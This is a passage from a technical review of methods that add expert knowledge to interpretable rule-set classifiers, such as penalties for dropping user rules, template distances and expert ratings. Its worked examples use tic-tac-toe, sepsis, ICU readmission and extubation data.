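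Nair's penalty is added for each user rule missing from the rule set, whereas the fixed penalty described earlier was added for each application the model approved against the rule. If the rule set contains "loan exceeds 3.6 times income" instead of the lender's 3.5, the full penalty is added, even if no application in the records has a loan between 3.5 and 3.6 times income. A user rule that stays in the rule set is guaranteed to apply to every possible application, because the rules are joined by "or", so satisfying any one of them is enough for the positive label. The linear classifier needed Farkas' theorem for this kind of guarantee.

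The penalty for dropping a user's rule also grows with the number of records, $n$. If a lender collects ten times as many records of the same kind, a bad rule causes ten times as many errors, but the penalty for dropping it is also ten times as large. A search that keeps the rule with 200 records will therefore tend to keep it with 2,000, even though the evidence against it is much stronger. If the penalty did not grow with $n$, the errors would eventually outweigh it.

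A rule cannot cause more false positives than the number of cases it covers. With a penalty of 10 for dropping a user rule, the search always keeps one that covers fewer than 10 training cases if it fits within the budget, even if all of those cases contradict it. This is useful when there are too few records to trust, but it also protects wrong rules about small groups.

Nair, Mattetti and colleagues had earlier used the same penalty in *What Changed?* to compare models before and after retraining. When a company retrains a model on slightly different data, the rules that describe it can look completely different even though its behaviour has hardly changed. They treated the old rules as user rules to keep the descriptions comparable. To test whether the method still detected real changes, they picked an old rule, flipped many of the labels of the cases it covered, and learned the rules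 again. With small values of $c_u$ and enough flipped labels, the method detected nearly all the changes. With $c_u = 0.1$, old rules often survived although the data no longer supported them. This is expected, because a penalty that large outweighs any evidence against a rule that covers less than a tenth of the cases.

Nair and colleagues found that much smaller values also kept the rule sets fairly stable, but offer no systematic way to choose $c_u$. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in production planning. An analyst proposes rules that a planner might be following, such as "no factory makes more than five products", and the method infers a weight for each rule from the planner's past decisions. A lender might similarly estimate how strongly its officers have held to a rule, though it may not always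 want to preserve their habits.

### Why user rules start in the pool

Column generation could easily overlook a user rule, because the pricing problem searches for conjunctions that reduce the Hamming loss and does not include the penalty for leaving out a user rule. Take the rule with 12 false positives and 4 rescued cases, and suppose that each rescued case has a dual value of 1 and the budget has room, so $\lambda = 0$. The rule's reduced cost is $12 - 4 = 8$, so the pricing problem would never generate it. With the penalty of 10, the reduced cost should be $8 - 10 = -2$, which makes the rule worth including.

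Nair and colleagues therefore put all user rules into the pool at the start. The linear program then includes the penalty directly, and the pricing problem can stay the same because the penalty concerns only rules already in the pool. However, the variable $w_k$ for each user rule needs an explicit upper limit of 1. Without user rules, no limit is needed because setting $w_k$ above 1 never improves the objective of the fractional problem. With the new term, selecting a user rule can itself improve the objective, so without a limit the solver could in effect select the same rule several times.

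For rules that must hold, such as a regulator's limit, Nair suggests a hard constraint that sets $w_k = 1$ for every user rule. These rules stay in the set however many errors they cause, and the search only decides which learned rules to add. Both mortgage rules can be hard constraints at once, because rules with the same label cannot contradict each other in a rule set joined by "or". The optimisation can still fail if the user rules exceed the budget. For example, if $C = 20$ and the user rules contain 25 conditions, the hard version has no solution, while the soft version drops some of the rules and incurs a penalty.

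Neither version can directly handle a user rule with the negative label, such as "approve if the applicant has a state guarantee". Selecting a rule can only add rejections, so it cannot stop the other rules from rejecting an application. The developer could swap the labels and learn rules for approval instead, but then neither version could directly handle the lender's two rejection rules.

### Tic-tac-toe

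Nair first tested the method on finished games of tic-tac-toe. The task is to predict from the final board whether x, who moves first, has won. The dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991), contains all 958 possible final boards. Eight rules describe every win, one for each row, column and diagonal, and each has three conditions.

With plenty of data, the task is too easy to show any benefit from user rules. Dash and colleagues had reached 100% accuracy with a complexity of 32, which by their count is the complexity of the eight true rules. Nair therefore withheld most of the data and supplied zero, two, four, six or all eight of the rules, with $c_u = 0.05$ and a budget of 24 conditions.

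With 5% of the data, the median accuracy was 59% without user rules and 100% with all eight. Partial sets of rules gave results in between. A program that always predicted a win would have done better than 59%, since x wins on about 65.3% of the boards, according to mldata's *uci-20070111 tic-tac-toe* (2007).

The perfect score, however, was certain in advance. The "user" supplied true rules, which never cause a false positive, so dropping them would not have improved the result. The eight rules also used all 24 conditions allowed, which left no room for learned rules. The runs with two, four or six rules are more informative because the program had to learn the rest. They show that correct partial knowledge can make up for missing data. A more realistic test of an expert would include some wrong rules, which these runs did not.

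### Survival after sepsis

For the other experiment, Nair extracted the records of 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis from a public database. Sepsis is a dangerous failure of the organs caused by infection. The task was to use each patient's age, gender, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs received to predict whether the patient would be alive 30 days after admission.

The expert input came from medical guidance that doctors should not give drugs for severe sepsis before those for mild sepsis, because doing so can lead to antibiotic resistance. Nair turned this into rules that predict survival if the patient received a drug of each kind. These rules lose much of the expert's point because they do not record which drug came first. They may also partly reflect how long patients survived, since a patient who dies on the first day has had less time to receive both drugs.

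Nair compared rule sets with and without the user rules at five budgets, from 5 to 30 conditions. Adding the user rules did not reduce accuracy, and improved it somewhat at a budget of 25. Both versions mostly outperformed a random forest with default settings. One rule set with a budget of 10 reached 82.9% accuracy using a user rule, "received vancomycin and metronidazole", and a learned rule with eight conditions on age, drugs and laboratory values. Nair warns that the rule set has not been clinically validated. He also does not report the share of patients who survived, so the 82.9% is hard to judge.

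The clearer difference was that user input brought the rules closer to the expert's own, with about the same accuracy. This is possible because a dataset often supports many different rule sets of almost equal quality, which researchers call the Rashomon set. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) develops ways to search it. When many rule sets are nearly tied, even a small penalty can lead the search to choose one that contains the expert's rules. But a rule set learned with the expert's rules as input will naturally resemble them, as Nair acknowledges. The experiment shows that the hospital could have more familiar rules without losing accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect better predictions.

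### Measuring whether two rules are alike

To compare rules, Nair uses semantic rule similarity, a score from *What Changed?* that depends only on how the rules are written. It starts with pairs of conditions:

| Two conditions | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different features | 0 | "age > 30" and "income > €40,000" |
| Same feature, different comparison | 0.25 | "age > 30" and "age < 30" |
| Same feature and comparison, different value | 0.5 | "age > 30" and "age > 40" |
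| Identical | 1 | "age > 30" and "age > 30" |

The comparisons < and ≤ count as the same for this purpose, as do > and ≥, but a pair that differs only in this way scores 0.5. An algorithm then pairs up the conditions of two rules so that the total $v$ is as large as possible. If the rules have $m$ and $m'$ conditions, their similarity is

$$\frac{2v}{m + m'}$$

The same procedure compares two rule sets by pairing their rules instead of their conditions. Suppose the lender's rule set is "loan-to-value ratio ≥ 90%" or "loan-to-income ratio > 3.5", and the learned one has the same first rule but a limit of 4.2 in the second. The pairs score 1 and 0.5, so the similarity of the rule sets is $2 \times 1.5 / 4 = 0.75$. A limit of 42 would give the same result, because the score doesn't depend on how far apart two values are. Nair and colleagues concede that the four scores are arbitrary.

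Two rules can be written similarly but cover different cases. In the paper's example, one rule covers people over 26 with a master's degree and the other covers people under 26 with a master's degree. No one satisfies both, yet their similarity based on how they are written is $2 \times 1.25 / 4 = 0.625$. The paper therefore also defines a statistical similarity, which divides the number of cases that satisfy both rules by the number that satisfy at least one. For these two rules, it is zero.

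A low similarity score can also mean that the program has found a better rule than the person's, although people may find it harder to recognise. Nair noticed that the tic-tac-toe program often described a diagonal win for x as three squares without an o, instead of three squares with an x. This rule is correct on every finished board, even if some of those squares are blank. Every line on which o could win crosses the diagonal, so if the diagonal contains no o, o has not won. The game can't be a draw either, because a draw fills the board, which would make the diagonal all x and therefore a win for x. The rule also covers some wins that the usual diagonal rule misses, yet its semantic similarity to that rule is only 0.25.

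### Rules about cases that are not in the data

Nair warns that the test data may lack the cases a user rule is meant for. Similarity to the expert's rules therefore matters more, because test accuracy may not show whether those rules help.

Suppose 1 application in 1,000 satisfies a user rule and the test set holds 500 applications. There is a 61% chance that none of them satisfies the rule. In that case, adding the rule to the rule set changes no test predictions, so the test accuracy stays the same whether the rule is right or wrong. A single application that satisfies the rule can change the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

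The optimisation cannot check a user rule that covers no training case. Such a rule causes no training errors, so any positive penalty for leaving it out keeps it in the rule set as long as the budget has room. Its quality then depends entirely on the person who wrote it. To check the rule, a developer could measure accuracy on only the cases it covers, wait for new records, or ask a second expert to judge invented cases.

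### Other constraints, and later rule learners

Users may also want to restrict a rule set without supplying any rule in full. Lawless and colleagues extend the integer program with hard limits on how much error rates may differ between groups of people. One version limits the gap between groups in the share of positive cases the rule set misses. On three datasets, their rule sets could satisfy stricter fairness limits than other readable classifiers, with a modest loss of accuracy.

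In *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*, Rudin and Ertekin learn an ordered list of rules, in which the first rule that applies determines the decision. Users can add constraints such as a false positive rate of at most 20%. The order can also avoid the problem with negative user rules. If the lender fixes "approve if the applicant has a state guarantee" at the top of the list, no later rule can overturn it. However, such lists are harder to read, because each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. Rudin and Ertekin also acknowledge that their method is slower than greedy ones and cannot handle huge datasets.

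*Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng and Röber, 2021) notes that methods based on integer programs become intractable once there are a few thousand integer variables. It avoids most of this problem by using a linear program throughout. Its column generation method still accepts constraints on fairness and readability, but the rules form an additive ensemble, in which each rule contributes to a combined score (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). A user's rule would therefore no longer decide a case by itself, because other rules could outweigh it.

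Two methods from 2024 choose their rules from those inside a tree ensemble, such as a random forest. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* lets users limit the number of rules and define their own measures of error and stability. It assigns each case to exactly one rule, so users could not simply add a rule that overlapped with the others. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* lets users write constraints as short logical statements, for example to exclude any rule that covers less than 5% of the cases. That constraint would remove rules about rare situations, which are where experts are most useful. The paper also warns that unreasonable constraints can leave no rule set that satisfies them.

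Hong and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, search for a single rule and let an expert specify which group of features each condition may use. They score each rule as the number of cases it covers minus 10 times the number it gets wrong. A rule that covers 60 cases and gets 2 wrong scores 40.

The restrictions can save a lot of time. On a heart-disease dataset, the search took 1,233 seconds when both conditions could use any feature, but 23 seconds when one had to use a categorical feature (such as type of chest pain) and the other a numerical one. The best score was 31 both times. On data about chest surgery, the restricted search was faster and found a better rule, with a score of 42 instead of 39, because the full search ran out of time.

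Most of this saving came from how the solver searched rather than from knowledge about the task. When Hong and Chen put the numerical condition first and the categorical one second, the heart-disease search took 947 seconds. The order does not change which cases satisfy both conditions, so the two searches had the same target rule.

A restriction can also exclude the best rule. On heart-failure data, the full search found a rule with a score of 61, while requiring one categorical and one numerical condition reduced the best score to 21. Hong and Chen grouped features only as numerical or categorical and did not test groups chosen by doctors. Their results therefore show how much a correct restriction can help and a wrong one can hurt, but not how often an expert would choose correctly.

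## Feedback when the rules are incomplete or unknown in advance

A penalty for dropping a user's rule works only if the user can supply a complete rule. Some users have only a template, and others have no feedback until they see the rules a program has learned and object to one.

### A price for straying from a template

For partial rules, Nair adds a different penalty to the Hamming loss $H$ and keeps the constraints of the integer program as they were:

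$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; H + c_p \sum_{k \in K} d(k, U')\, w_k$$

Here $U'$ is the set of templates, $d(k, U')$ is the distance between conjunction $k$ and those templates, and $c_p$ is the penalty weight.

Nair leaves the distance open, but suggests basing it either on how the rules are written or on which cases they cover. A simple choice is one minus the similarity to the closest template. Suppose the lender's template is "loan-to-income ratio above roughly 3.5", and the budget has room for one of two candidates:

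| Candidate rule | Hamming loss | Distance | Total if $c_p = 4$ | Total if $c_p = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-income ratio > 4.2 | 14 | 0.5 | 16 | 19 |
| Age < 25 | 11 | 1 | 15 | 21 |

The first candidate has the same feature and comparison as the template but a different value, so its semantic similarity is 0.5. The second shares nothing with the template. The program picks the age rule if $c_p$ is below 6 and the income rule if it is above 6.

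The semantic score gives every threshold other than the lender's guess of 3.5 the same distance, so it keeps the program on the right feature but does not draw the threshold towards the guess. A distance based on coverage does draw it closer, because the distance shrinks as the threshold approaches 3.5. If 50 past applications exceed 3.5 times income and 30 of them exceed 4.2, the rule with 4.2 has a distance of $1 - 30/50 = 0.4$. A threshold of 3.6 that covers 48 of the 50 has a distance of 0.04. However, this method requires at least a rough guess, because a template with no threshold has no coverage to compare.

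A good rule about the loan-to-value ratio is far from an income template, so it receives the full penalty even though the lender never meant to discourage it. The program also doesn't have to fill in the template, since an empty rule set receives no penalty. Unlike the weight on complete user rules, $c_p$ is not multiplied by the number of records, so the data outweigh the template as records are added, which seems right because the user was unsure of it.

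### Why the search needs to know about the template

Unlike the penalty for dropping a complete rule, a template penalty applies to every conjunction the search might find, so the reduced cost needs another term:

$$\text{new reduced cost} = \text{old reduced cost} + c_p\, d(k, U')$$

Suppose that without this term the age rule has a reduced cost of −8 and the income rule −6. With $c_p = 10$, the true values are $-8 + 10 = 2$ and $-6 + 5 = -1$, so only the income rule can improve the solution. A search that leaves out the term returns the age rule. The linear program includes the penalty, so it doesn't use that rule and the prices stay the same. The next search returns the age rule again, and the income rule never enters the pool.

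Including the term makes the search harder because both similarity measures are ratios, which do not fit directly into a linear objective. A developer could instead add a fixed penalty for each condition on a feature outside the template. This is easy to add because the search already has a yes/no variable for each feature.

Both of Nair's experiments use complete rules rather than templates, so they don't show how well this penalty works or how to set $c_p$.

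### Forcing a feature in, or keeping it out

*GuideR* (Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś, 2018) offers some evidence on a stricter version of the same idea, in which users name preferred and forbidden features. The program builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that improves it most, then prunes conditions that don't help. If the user prefers a feature, the program tries it first, chooses its threshold from the data, and cannot prune the resulting condition.

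One of their tests comes close to comparing complete rules with templates. It used the records of 187 children who had received bone-marrow transplants, with guidance based on the hypothesis that a larger dose of a certain type of stem cell prolongs survival. In one version, the researchers wrote four complete rules with the dose threshold at 10 million cells per kilogram. In another, they required a condition on the dose but left the threshold blank and allowed further conditions. One of the resulting rules had a threshold of 13.055 million. The error in the predicted survival chances was 0.221 with the complete rules, 0.225 with the blank threshold and 0.212 with no guidance. None of the guided versions differed significantly from the unguided one, but 187 patients are too few to rule out a modest difference.

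Another test used rules to predict strong tremors in coal mines, with data from 2,584 work shifts, 170 of which came just before such a tremor. The score is the geometric mean of the share of pre-tremor shifts and the share of quiet shifts that the rules classified correctly.

| Guidance | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.708 |
| Prefer the number of pulses at the most active geophone | 0.711 |
| Use one of three official hazard ratings in every rule | 0.580 |
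| Forbid four features based on geophones | 0.701 |
| Forbid the features based on seismometers | 0.622 |

Preferring the pulse count left the score about the same and reduced the number of rules from 67 to 39. Requiring rules to include the hazard ratings hurt the results most, although mining specialists had developed those ratings for this purpose. Knowing that a feature is relevant is therefore not a good enough reason to require it in every rule.

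Sikora and colleagues conclude that geophones are indispensable, but by their own definitions, the score fell when they banned the seismometer features. The geophone ban was also incomplete because it left in two features that record the energy measured by the same geophone. A program can often recover much of a banned feature's information from the remaining features.

In a third test, on methane levels in a mine, some guidance did improve the predictions. Requiring five rules to start from "the cutting machine is running and methane is below 1%" reduced the relative error from 0.918 to 0.793. Requiring three chosen features in every rule raised the error to 1.174, which is worse than always predicting the average. The researchers tried four kinds of guidance on one split of the data, so the best result probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat.

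### Objecting to a learned rule

The methods above all require user input before training. *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) describes a program that first learns a rule set from the data and then has an expert read it. The expert only makes objections of the form "remove this rule because this variable is irrelevant", whereas some other systems require a score for every rule. The program deletes the rule, searches for the best addition to the remaining rules that does not use the variable, and adds it.

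The expert cannot write the replacement rule because Yang wants the data to remain the main influence on the rules, which is meant to prevent arbitrary or malicious edits. Without the reason attached to the objection, the search could return the rule it had just deleted.

This kind of repair is practical only if the expert can judge a rule by itself and remove it without changing the others. Many rule learners don't allow this. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, illustrate the problem with rules for flight delays. One rule gives a 72% chance of delay in winter snow, and another gives 35% for evening departures from a large hub. In an ordered list with the snow rule first, the hub rule applies only when there is no winter snow, so deleting the snow rule also changes which flights the hub rule covers.

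Rule sets described as unordered often have a hidden order. When two rules give different labels for the same case, the program may follow whichever was more accurate in training, so the lower-ranked rule has an exception that isn't stated in the rule itself. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Probabilistic Rule Sets Ready for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that these exceptions act as extra rules, so even simple "like" or "dislike" feedback can become a lot of work. The rule sets joined by "or" in the previous section avoid this problem because all their rules give the same label, but they provide no probabilities.

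### Overlaps without an order

Yang and van Leeuwen's model estimates each rule's probability from all the training cases it covers, whether or not other rules cover them too. For a case that satisfies several rules, the model uses the share of positives among all the cases that satisfy at least one of them. If $I$ is the set of rules the new case satisfies, then

$$\hat P(\text{positive}) = \frac{\text{positive training cases that satisfy at least one rule in } I}{\text{training cases that satisfy at least one rule in } I}$$

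Suppose the snow rule covers 100 flights, of which 72 were late, and the hub rule covers 300, of which 105 were late. Twenty flights, 15 of them late, fall under both rules. Together the rules cover $100 + 300 - 20 = 380$ flights, of which $72 + 105 - 15 = 162$ were late. The estimated chance of delay for an evening flight from a snowy hub is therefore $162/380$, or about 43%.

This is a poor estimate, since 75% of the flights in the overlap were late. Yang and van Leeuwen accept such errors because estimates from small overlaps are unreliable, and because giving the overlap its own probability would again mean that a rule no longer applied as written. They prove that overlapping rules with different probabilities make the model fit worse, so training tends to favour rules that agree where they overlap.

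If an expert deletes the snow rule, the hub rule still covers the same 300 flights and gives 35%. In the ordered list, the hub rule's estimate would have been 32%, based on the 280 flights without snow, and deleting the snow rule would have raised it to 35%.

Deleting the snow rule leaves the other rules unchanged but still changes some forecasts. The predicted chance of delay for the 20 flights in the overlap drops from 43% to 35%. The 80 flights that only the snow rule covered, 57 of them late, join the flights that no rule covers, which all get the default prediction. If that group had 1,000 flights and a 15% chance of delay, adding the 80 raises the default prediction to 19%.

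The program chooses rules by the minimum description length principle, which favours the rule set that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and the data. It accepts a longer rule only if the rule shortens the description of the labels enough to offset its extra length, so the user doesn't need to tune a separate penalty for complexity. When searching for a replacement, the program uses the same criterion and picks the rule that shortens the description most for each additional case it covers.

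### The Leiden intensive-care pilot

Yang tried this on records from the intensive-care unit of Leiden University Medical Center. The task was to predict which patients would return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it, as about 7% did. There were 9,737 patients in the training data, 2,435 in the test data, and 550 features. The program learned five rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Readmitted | Training patients |
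|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest urea ≥ 12.1 and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours ≥ 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
| 2 | Longest clotting time (APTT) ≥ 43.1 and mean urea ≥ 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| 3 | Mean white-cell count in the last 24 hours ≥ 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| 4 | At least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours, and specialty not "ICCTC" | 13.1% | 1,979 |
| 5 | At least 2 platelet measurements in the first 24 hours, last urea < 9.2, and specialty "ICCTC" | 1.9% | 3,922 |
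| – | None of the above | 5.9% | 3,220 |

The AUC on the test data was 0.705. A decision tree with 25 rules reached 0.690, and an older rule learner needed 851 rules to reach 0.641.

One expert from the hospital reviewed the rules and made two objections. Yang applied each objection separately to the original rule set, so no version followed both.

The expert first objected to the platelet variable in rule 5. The replacement rule required at least two white-cell measurements in the first 24 hours and was otherwise identical. It covered 3,958 patients, gave the same 1.9% risk, and changed the AUC to 0.706. Yang calls the resemblance a coincidence, because the program could have chosen any other conditions. But a routine blood count usually measures both platelets and white cells, so the two variables probably carry nearly the same information. If the expert objected because the number of tests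 is weak evidence about the patient, the new rule has the same fault. We can't tell whether that was the reason, and the expert did let the potassium rule stand.

The second objection was to rule 3, which had only one condition. The program replaced it with "no value for C-reactive protein in the last 24 hours", which covered 839 patients, whose readmission risk was 3.0%. C-reactive protein is a marker of inflammation, and a missing value may mean that the doctors saw no reason to order the test. In that case, the new rule would depend on the doctors' habits and could fail if the hospital started testing everyone.

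Rule 3 picked out a group with more than twice the average risk, about 75 of whom were readmitted, but its replacement also differs in that it picks out a group with less than half the average risk. Patients with a high white-cell count who satisfy no other rule now get the default prediction. This can happen because the search looks for the most useful addition to the whole rule set, without requiring the new rule to cover the patients the deleted rule described.

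The change barely affected the AUC, which went from 0.705 to 0.704. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients overall, so better ranking at the low end can offset worse ranking at the high end. Excluding a variable guarantees that the new rule doesn't use it, but not that the new rule makes medical sense.

The pilot shows that a program can drop a variable an expert dislikes with almost no loss in AUC, at least on this dataset. Yang expects this to increase doctors' trust but says only a user study could confirm it. He does not report showing the replacements to the expert, which would have been an easy way to catch the second one.

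### Other ways to repair a rule

One alternative is to keep as much of the rejected rule as possible. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) describes a program that learns constraints by asking a user about candidates. When the program rejects a candidate, it tries versions with one variable removed, in case the original involved too many. Applied to rule 5, this would keep the conditions on urea and specialty and drop the one on platelets. It would not have helped with rule 3, which has only one variable.

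An expert may also find a rule too general. Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that the expert could then ask for a narrower rule that includes the missing variable and serves as an exception to the general one. Yang adds that even a failed request would be informative. If the best rule with the suggested variable makes the model worse, the data may not contain the pattern the expert has in mind.

### Asking during training

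The expert in Leiden saw only finished rules. Zhang (2023), in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Rule Learning via Reinforcement Learning*, brings the expert in while the program is still building them. The program grows a decision tree, in which each path from the top to the bottom is a rule. At each step it picks a group of cases and a feature to split the group by, and the expert says whether the split is a good one. The reward for the split is

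$$\text{reward} = \text{information gain} \pm c$$

where information gain measures how much better the split separates the labels, and the sign is plus if the expert approves and minus if not. Reinforcement learning then looks for a sequence of splits with a high total reward. This allows it to accept a split that gains little at once but makes a later one more useful, which ordinary tree learners, choosing one split at a time, tend to miss.

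Zhang tested this on 100 simulated cases with ten yes/no features, using a simulated expert whose answers came from a tree designed in advance. The expert's answers improved accuracy when the labels contained a little noise, but helped less when there was almost none, because the program then did well without help. More accurate experts helped more, and wrong answers did no harm, perhaps because $c$ was only 0.001 and could affect only choices between splits of nearly equal value. Zhang did not compare the method with standard tree learners or test it with a human expert, so the results show only that it can work under favourable conditions.

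The program also requests feedback on every split, but a real expert's time is limited. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) divides a fixed amount of the expert's time between judging candidate rules and labelling single cases. An approved rule provisionally labels all the cases it covers. If judging a rule takes as long as labelling five cases, approving one that covers 200 cases yields forty times as many labels in the same time, though some will be wrong.

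*SynAct* (2026) describes a system that decides when to ask an expert about the decisions of a multi-step agent built on a large language model. The system runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the runs. If they diverge at a decision that affects the outcome, it asks the expert about that decision and can store the answer as a rule for later tasks. It leaves other doubtful cases to the agent's own review, which requires none of the expert's time. After adding a rule, it runs the agent again before choosing the next question, because fixing one kind of error can expose others.

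## Expert ratings of learned rules, and portability to new settings

Yang tested the replacement rules in Leiden on other patients from the same intensive-care unit. A rule that depends on the unit's habits still predicts well for those patients, so deleting it can hardly raise the score. Deleting a rule because an expert objects to it is more likely to improve predictions in another hospital, or in the same hospital some years later.

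*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) cites a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records because doctors treated patients with asthma faster and more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. A doctor reading the rule would probably have objected.

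Gennatas and colleagues turned this kind of objection into a procedure called expert-augmented machine learning. Experts rate every rule in a model without seeing the recorded outcomes. The procedure then removes the rules on which the ratings and the records differ most, or reduces their influence.

### How ratings change a model

The procedure starts with RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008. A program first trains many small decision trees by gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors. It then converts each path through a tree into a rule, as *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) describes.

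Each rule $k$ becomes a yes/no feature $r_k(x)$, which is 1 if case $x$ satisfies the rule and 0 if not. A linear model adds them up:

$$\text{score}(x) = c_0 + \sum_k c_k\, r_k(x)$$

A higher score means a higher predicted chance of the outcome. The program fits the coefficients $c_k$ with the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_k |c_k|$ to the loss. This sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their rules from the model. Each satisfied rule only raises or lowers the score, so developers can weaken a rule without deleting it.

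The experts then answer one question per rule. They see the typical value and range of each variable in the rule's subgroup, next to the same figures for all patients, and judge on a five-point scale whether the subgroup's risk is higher or lower. The developers rank the rules by the experts' average answer and again by the subgroup's actual rate of the outcome. They divide the gap between the two ranks by the standard deviation (SD) of the experts' answers, which measures how much the experts disagreed among themselves:

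$$d_k = \frac{\text{model rank}_k - \text{expert rank}_k}{\text{SD}_k}$$

The hard version of the method deletes the rules with the largest $|d_k|$ and refits the rest. The soft version keeps every rule but refits the coefficients with a penalty that grows with $|d_k|$:

$$\min_{c}\; \sum_i L\big(y_i, \text{score}(x_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_k |d_k|\, c_k^2$$

This is a form of ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, so it shrinks them without making them exactly zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the ratings count overall.

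### One rule from start to finish

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. Every four hours, the model predicts whether staff will successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five clinicians rated the model's 46 rules.

One rule covers children who have had the tube for only 12 hours, are fairly lightly sedated, and were not charted as ineligible for a breathing trial. In the training data, the success rate in this subgroup was zero, so the rule had the lowest model rank, 1. On average, the clinicians rated these children's chance of success between "somewhat higher" and "much higher" than other children's, which put the rule at rank 43. The SD of their answers was 0.65, so $d_k$ is about $(1 - 43)/0.65 \approx -65$, by far the most extreme value.

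As a simplified example, suppose the data alone would give a rule the coefficient $b$, and ignore the other rules. Minimising $(b - c)^2 + \lambda |d_k| c^2$ over $c$ then gives $c = b/(1 + \lambda |d_k|)$. If $\lambda = 0.02$, a rule with $|d_k| \approx 66$ keeps 43% of its coefficient, while a rule with $|d_k| = 1$ keeps 98%. The hard version removes the rule with $|d_k| \approx 66$ first.

The subgroup's success rate was 0 in the training data, but 0.2 in later data from the same unit and 0.4 in a second unit. The clinicians may still have been right for the wrong reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that some of them pictured a child whom staff had judged ready after 12 hours, when the rule meant only that the child still had the tube then.

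Dividing by the SD can matter more than the size of the gap. Another rule in this study had a gap of 9 places and an SD of 0.29, which gives 31. A third had a gap of 22 places, but the clinicians disagreed about it (SD 1.06), so its value is 21 and its penalty is smaller.

The original soft version limits this effect. Gennatas and colleagues multiply the ridge penalty for each rule by

$$1 + \gamma\, \frac{|\text{model rank}_k - \text{expert rank}_k|}{\text{SD}_k + 4\,\text{SD}_{\max}}$$

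where $\text{SD}_{\max}$ is the largest SD of any rule and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the ratings. The denominator can only vary between 4 and 5 times $\text{SD}_{\max}$, so agreement among the experts changes the extra penalty by at most 20%. It also keeps the penalty finite if all the experts give the same answer.

### What the disagreements revealed

Gennatas and colleagues developed the method on 24,508 intensive-care cases recorded between 2001 and 2008 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model predicted death in hospital from 17 features. The lasso reduced about 2,000 rules to 126, and fifteen clinicians in San Francisco each rated all 126, taking 41 minutes on average. The researchers think rating all 2,000 might improve the results, but at that speed it would take each clinician about 11 hours.

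The clinicians' ratings were broadly right. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by rating, the death rate rose from each group to the next. They found two faults in the data by examining the largest disagreements.

One concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a patient responds to the outside world. A low score normally means grave illness, and the clinicians rated a subgroup with low scores as being at much higher risk than it was. They overestimated the risk because the database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness staff cannot assess. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

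The other fault involved the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, yet two rules linked it to a higher risk than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two rules had thresholds just above that, at about 337 and 342, so they excluded everyone with a filled-in value. Only 6% of patients with a missing ratio had a breathing tube, compared with 60% of those with a measured ratio. The rules therefore partly selected patients with a tube, and having a tube was not one of the 17 features. Among patients above the 337 threshold, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one.

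The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They overestimated the risk for people over 80 whose other values were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin, which other studies had already linked to death. The formula treats these errors the same way as faults in the data, so it also penalises sound rules about urea. Someone who reads the list of disagreements can distinguish the two, and can sometimes find a better fix. In this case, the developers could add a column recording whether the patient has a breathing tube.

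### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

Gennatas and colleagues tested the model on a later release of the Boston database. It contains the same patients, with many values recomputed from the raw records, and new patients treated from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital switched software. Deleting the rules with the largest disagreements lowered the AUC on the original data but raised it on both the recomputed records and the new patients. When only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left, the AUC fell again, presumably because the model had become too simple.

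The soft version also did better on the changed data when it used the ratings than when it used an ordinary ridge penalty. This comparison is useful because shrinking coefficients can make a model more robust even without expert input. The new patients are the stronger test, since the recomputed records include patients used for training. But the new patients came from the same hospital, so the study shows that the model held up better over time but not how it would do in another hospital.

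The researchers also report that models limited to rules with fairly close agreement needed less training data. When tested on the later release, these models reached their best accuracy with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. However, the program had already used some 17,000 patients to find the rules, and the 400 served only to refit the coefficients, so a hospital with 400 records could not have started from scratch. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the later release, which suggests that the ratings helped with the change in the data rather than with small samples in general.

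Developers need a validation set from a different setting to choose $\lambda$, or the number of rules to delete, and a third dataset for the final test. If they tune on held-out data from the same source as the training data, spurious patterns still improve predictions, and with enough data the best choice is to ignore the experts.

Digitale and colleagues had no such validation set. They trained on an academic referral unit and tested on later patients from that unit and on a community-based unit, using data on 1,436 intubations in all. Without a way to choose between versions, they reported all of them:

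| Model | AUC in the first unit | AUC in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| No expert input | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft version | 0.812 | 0.796 |
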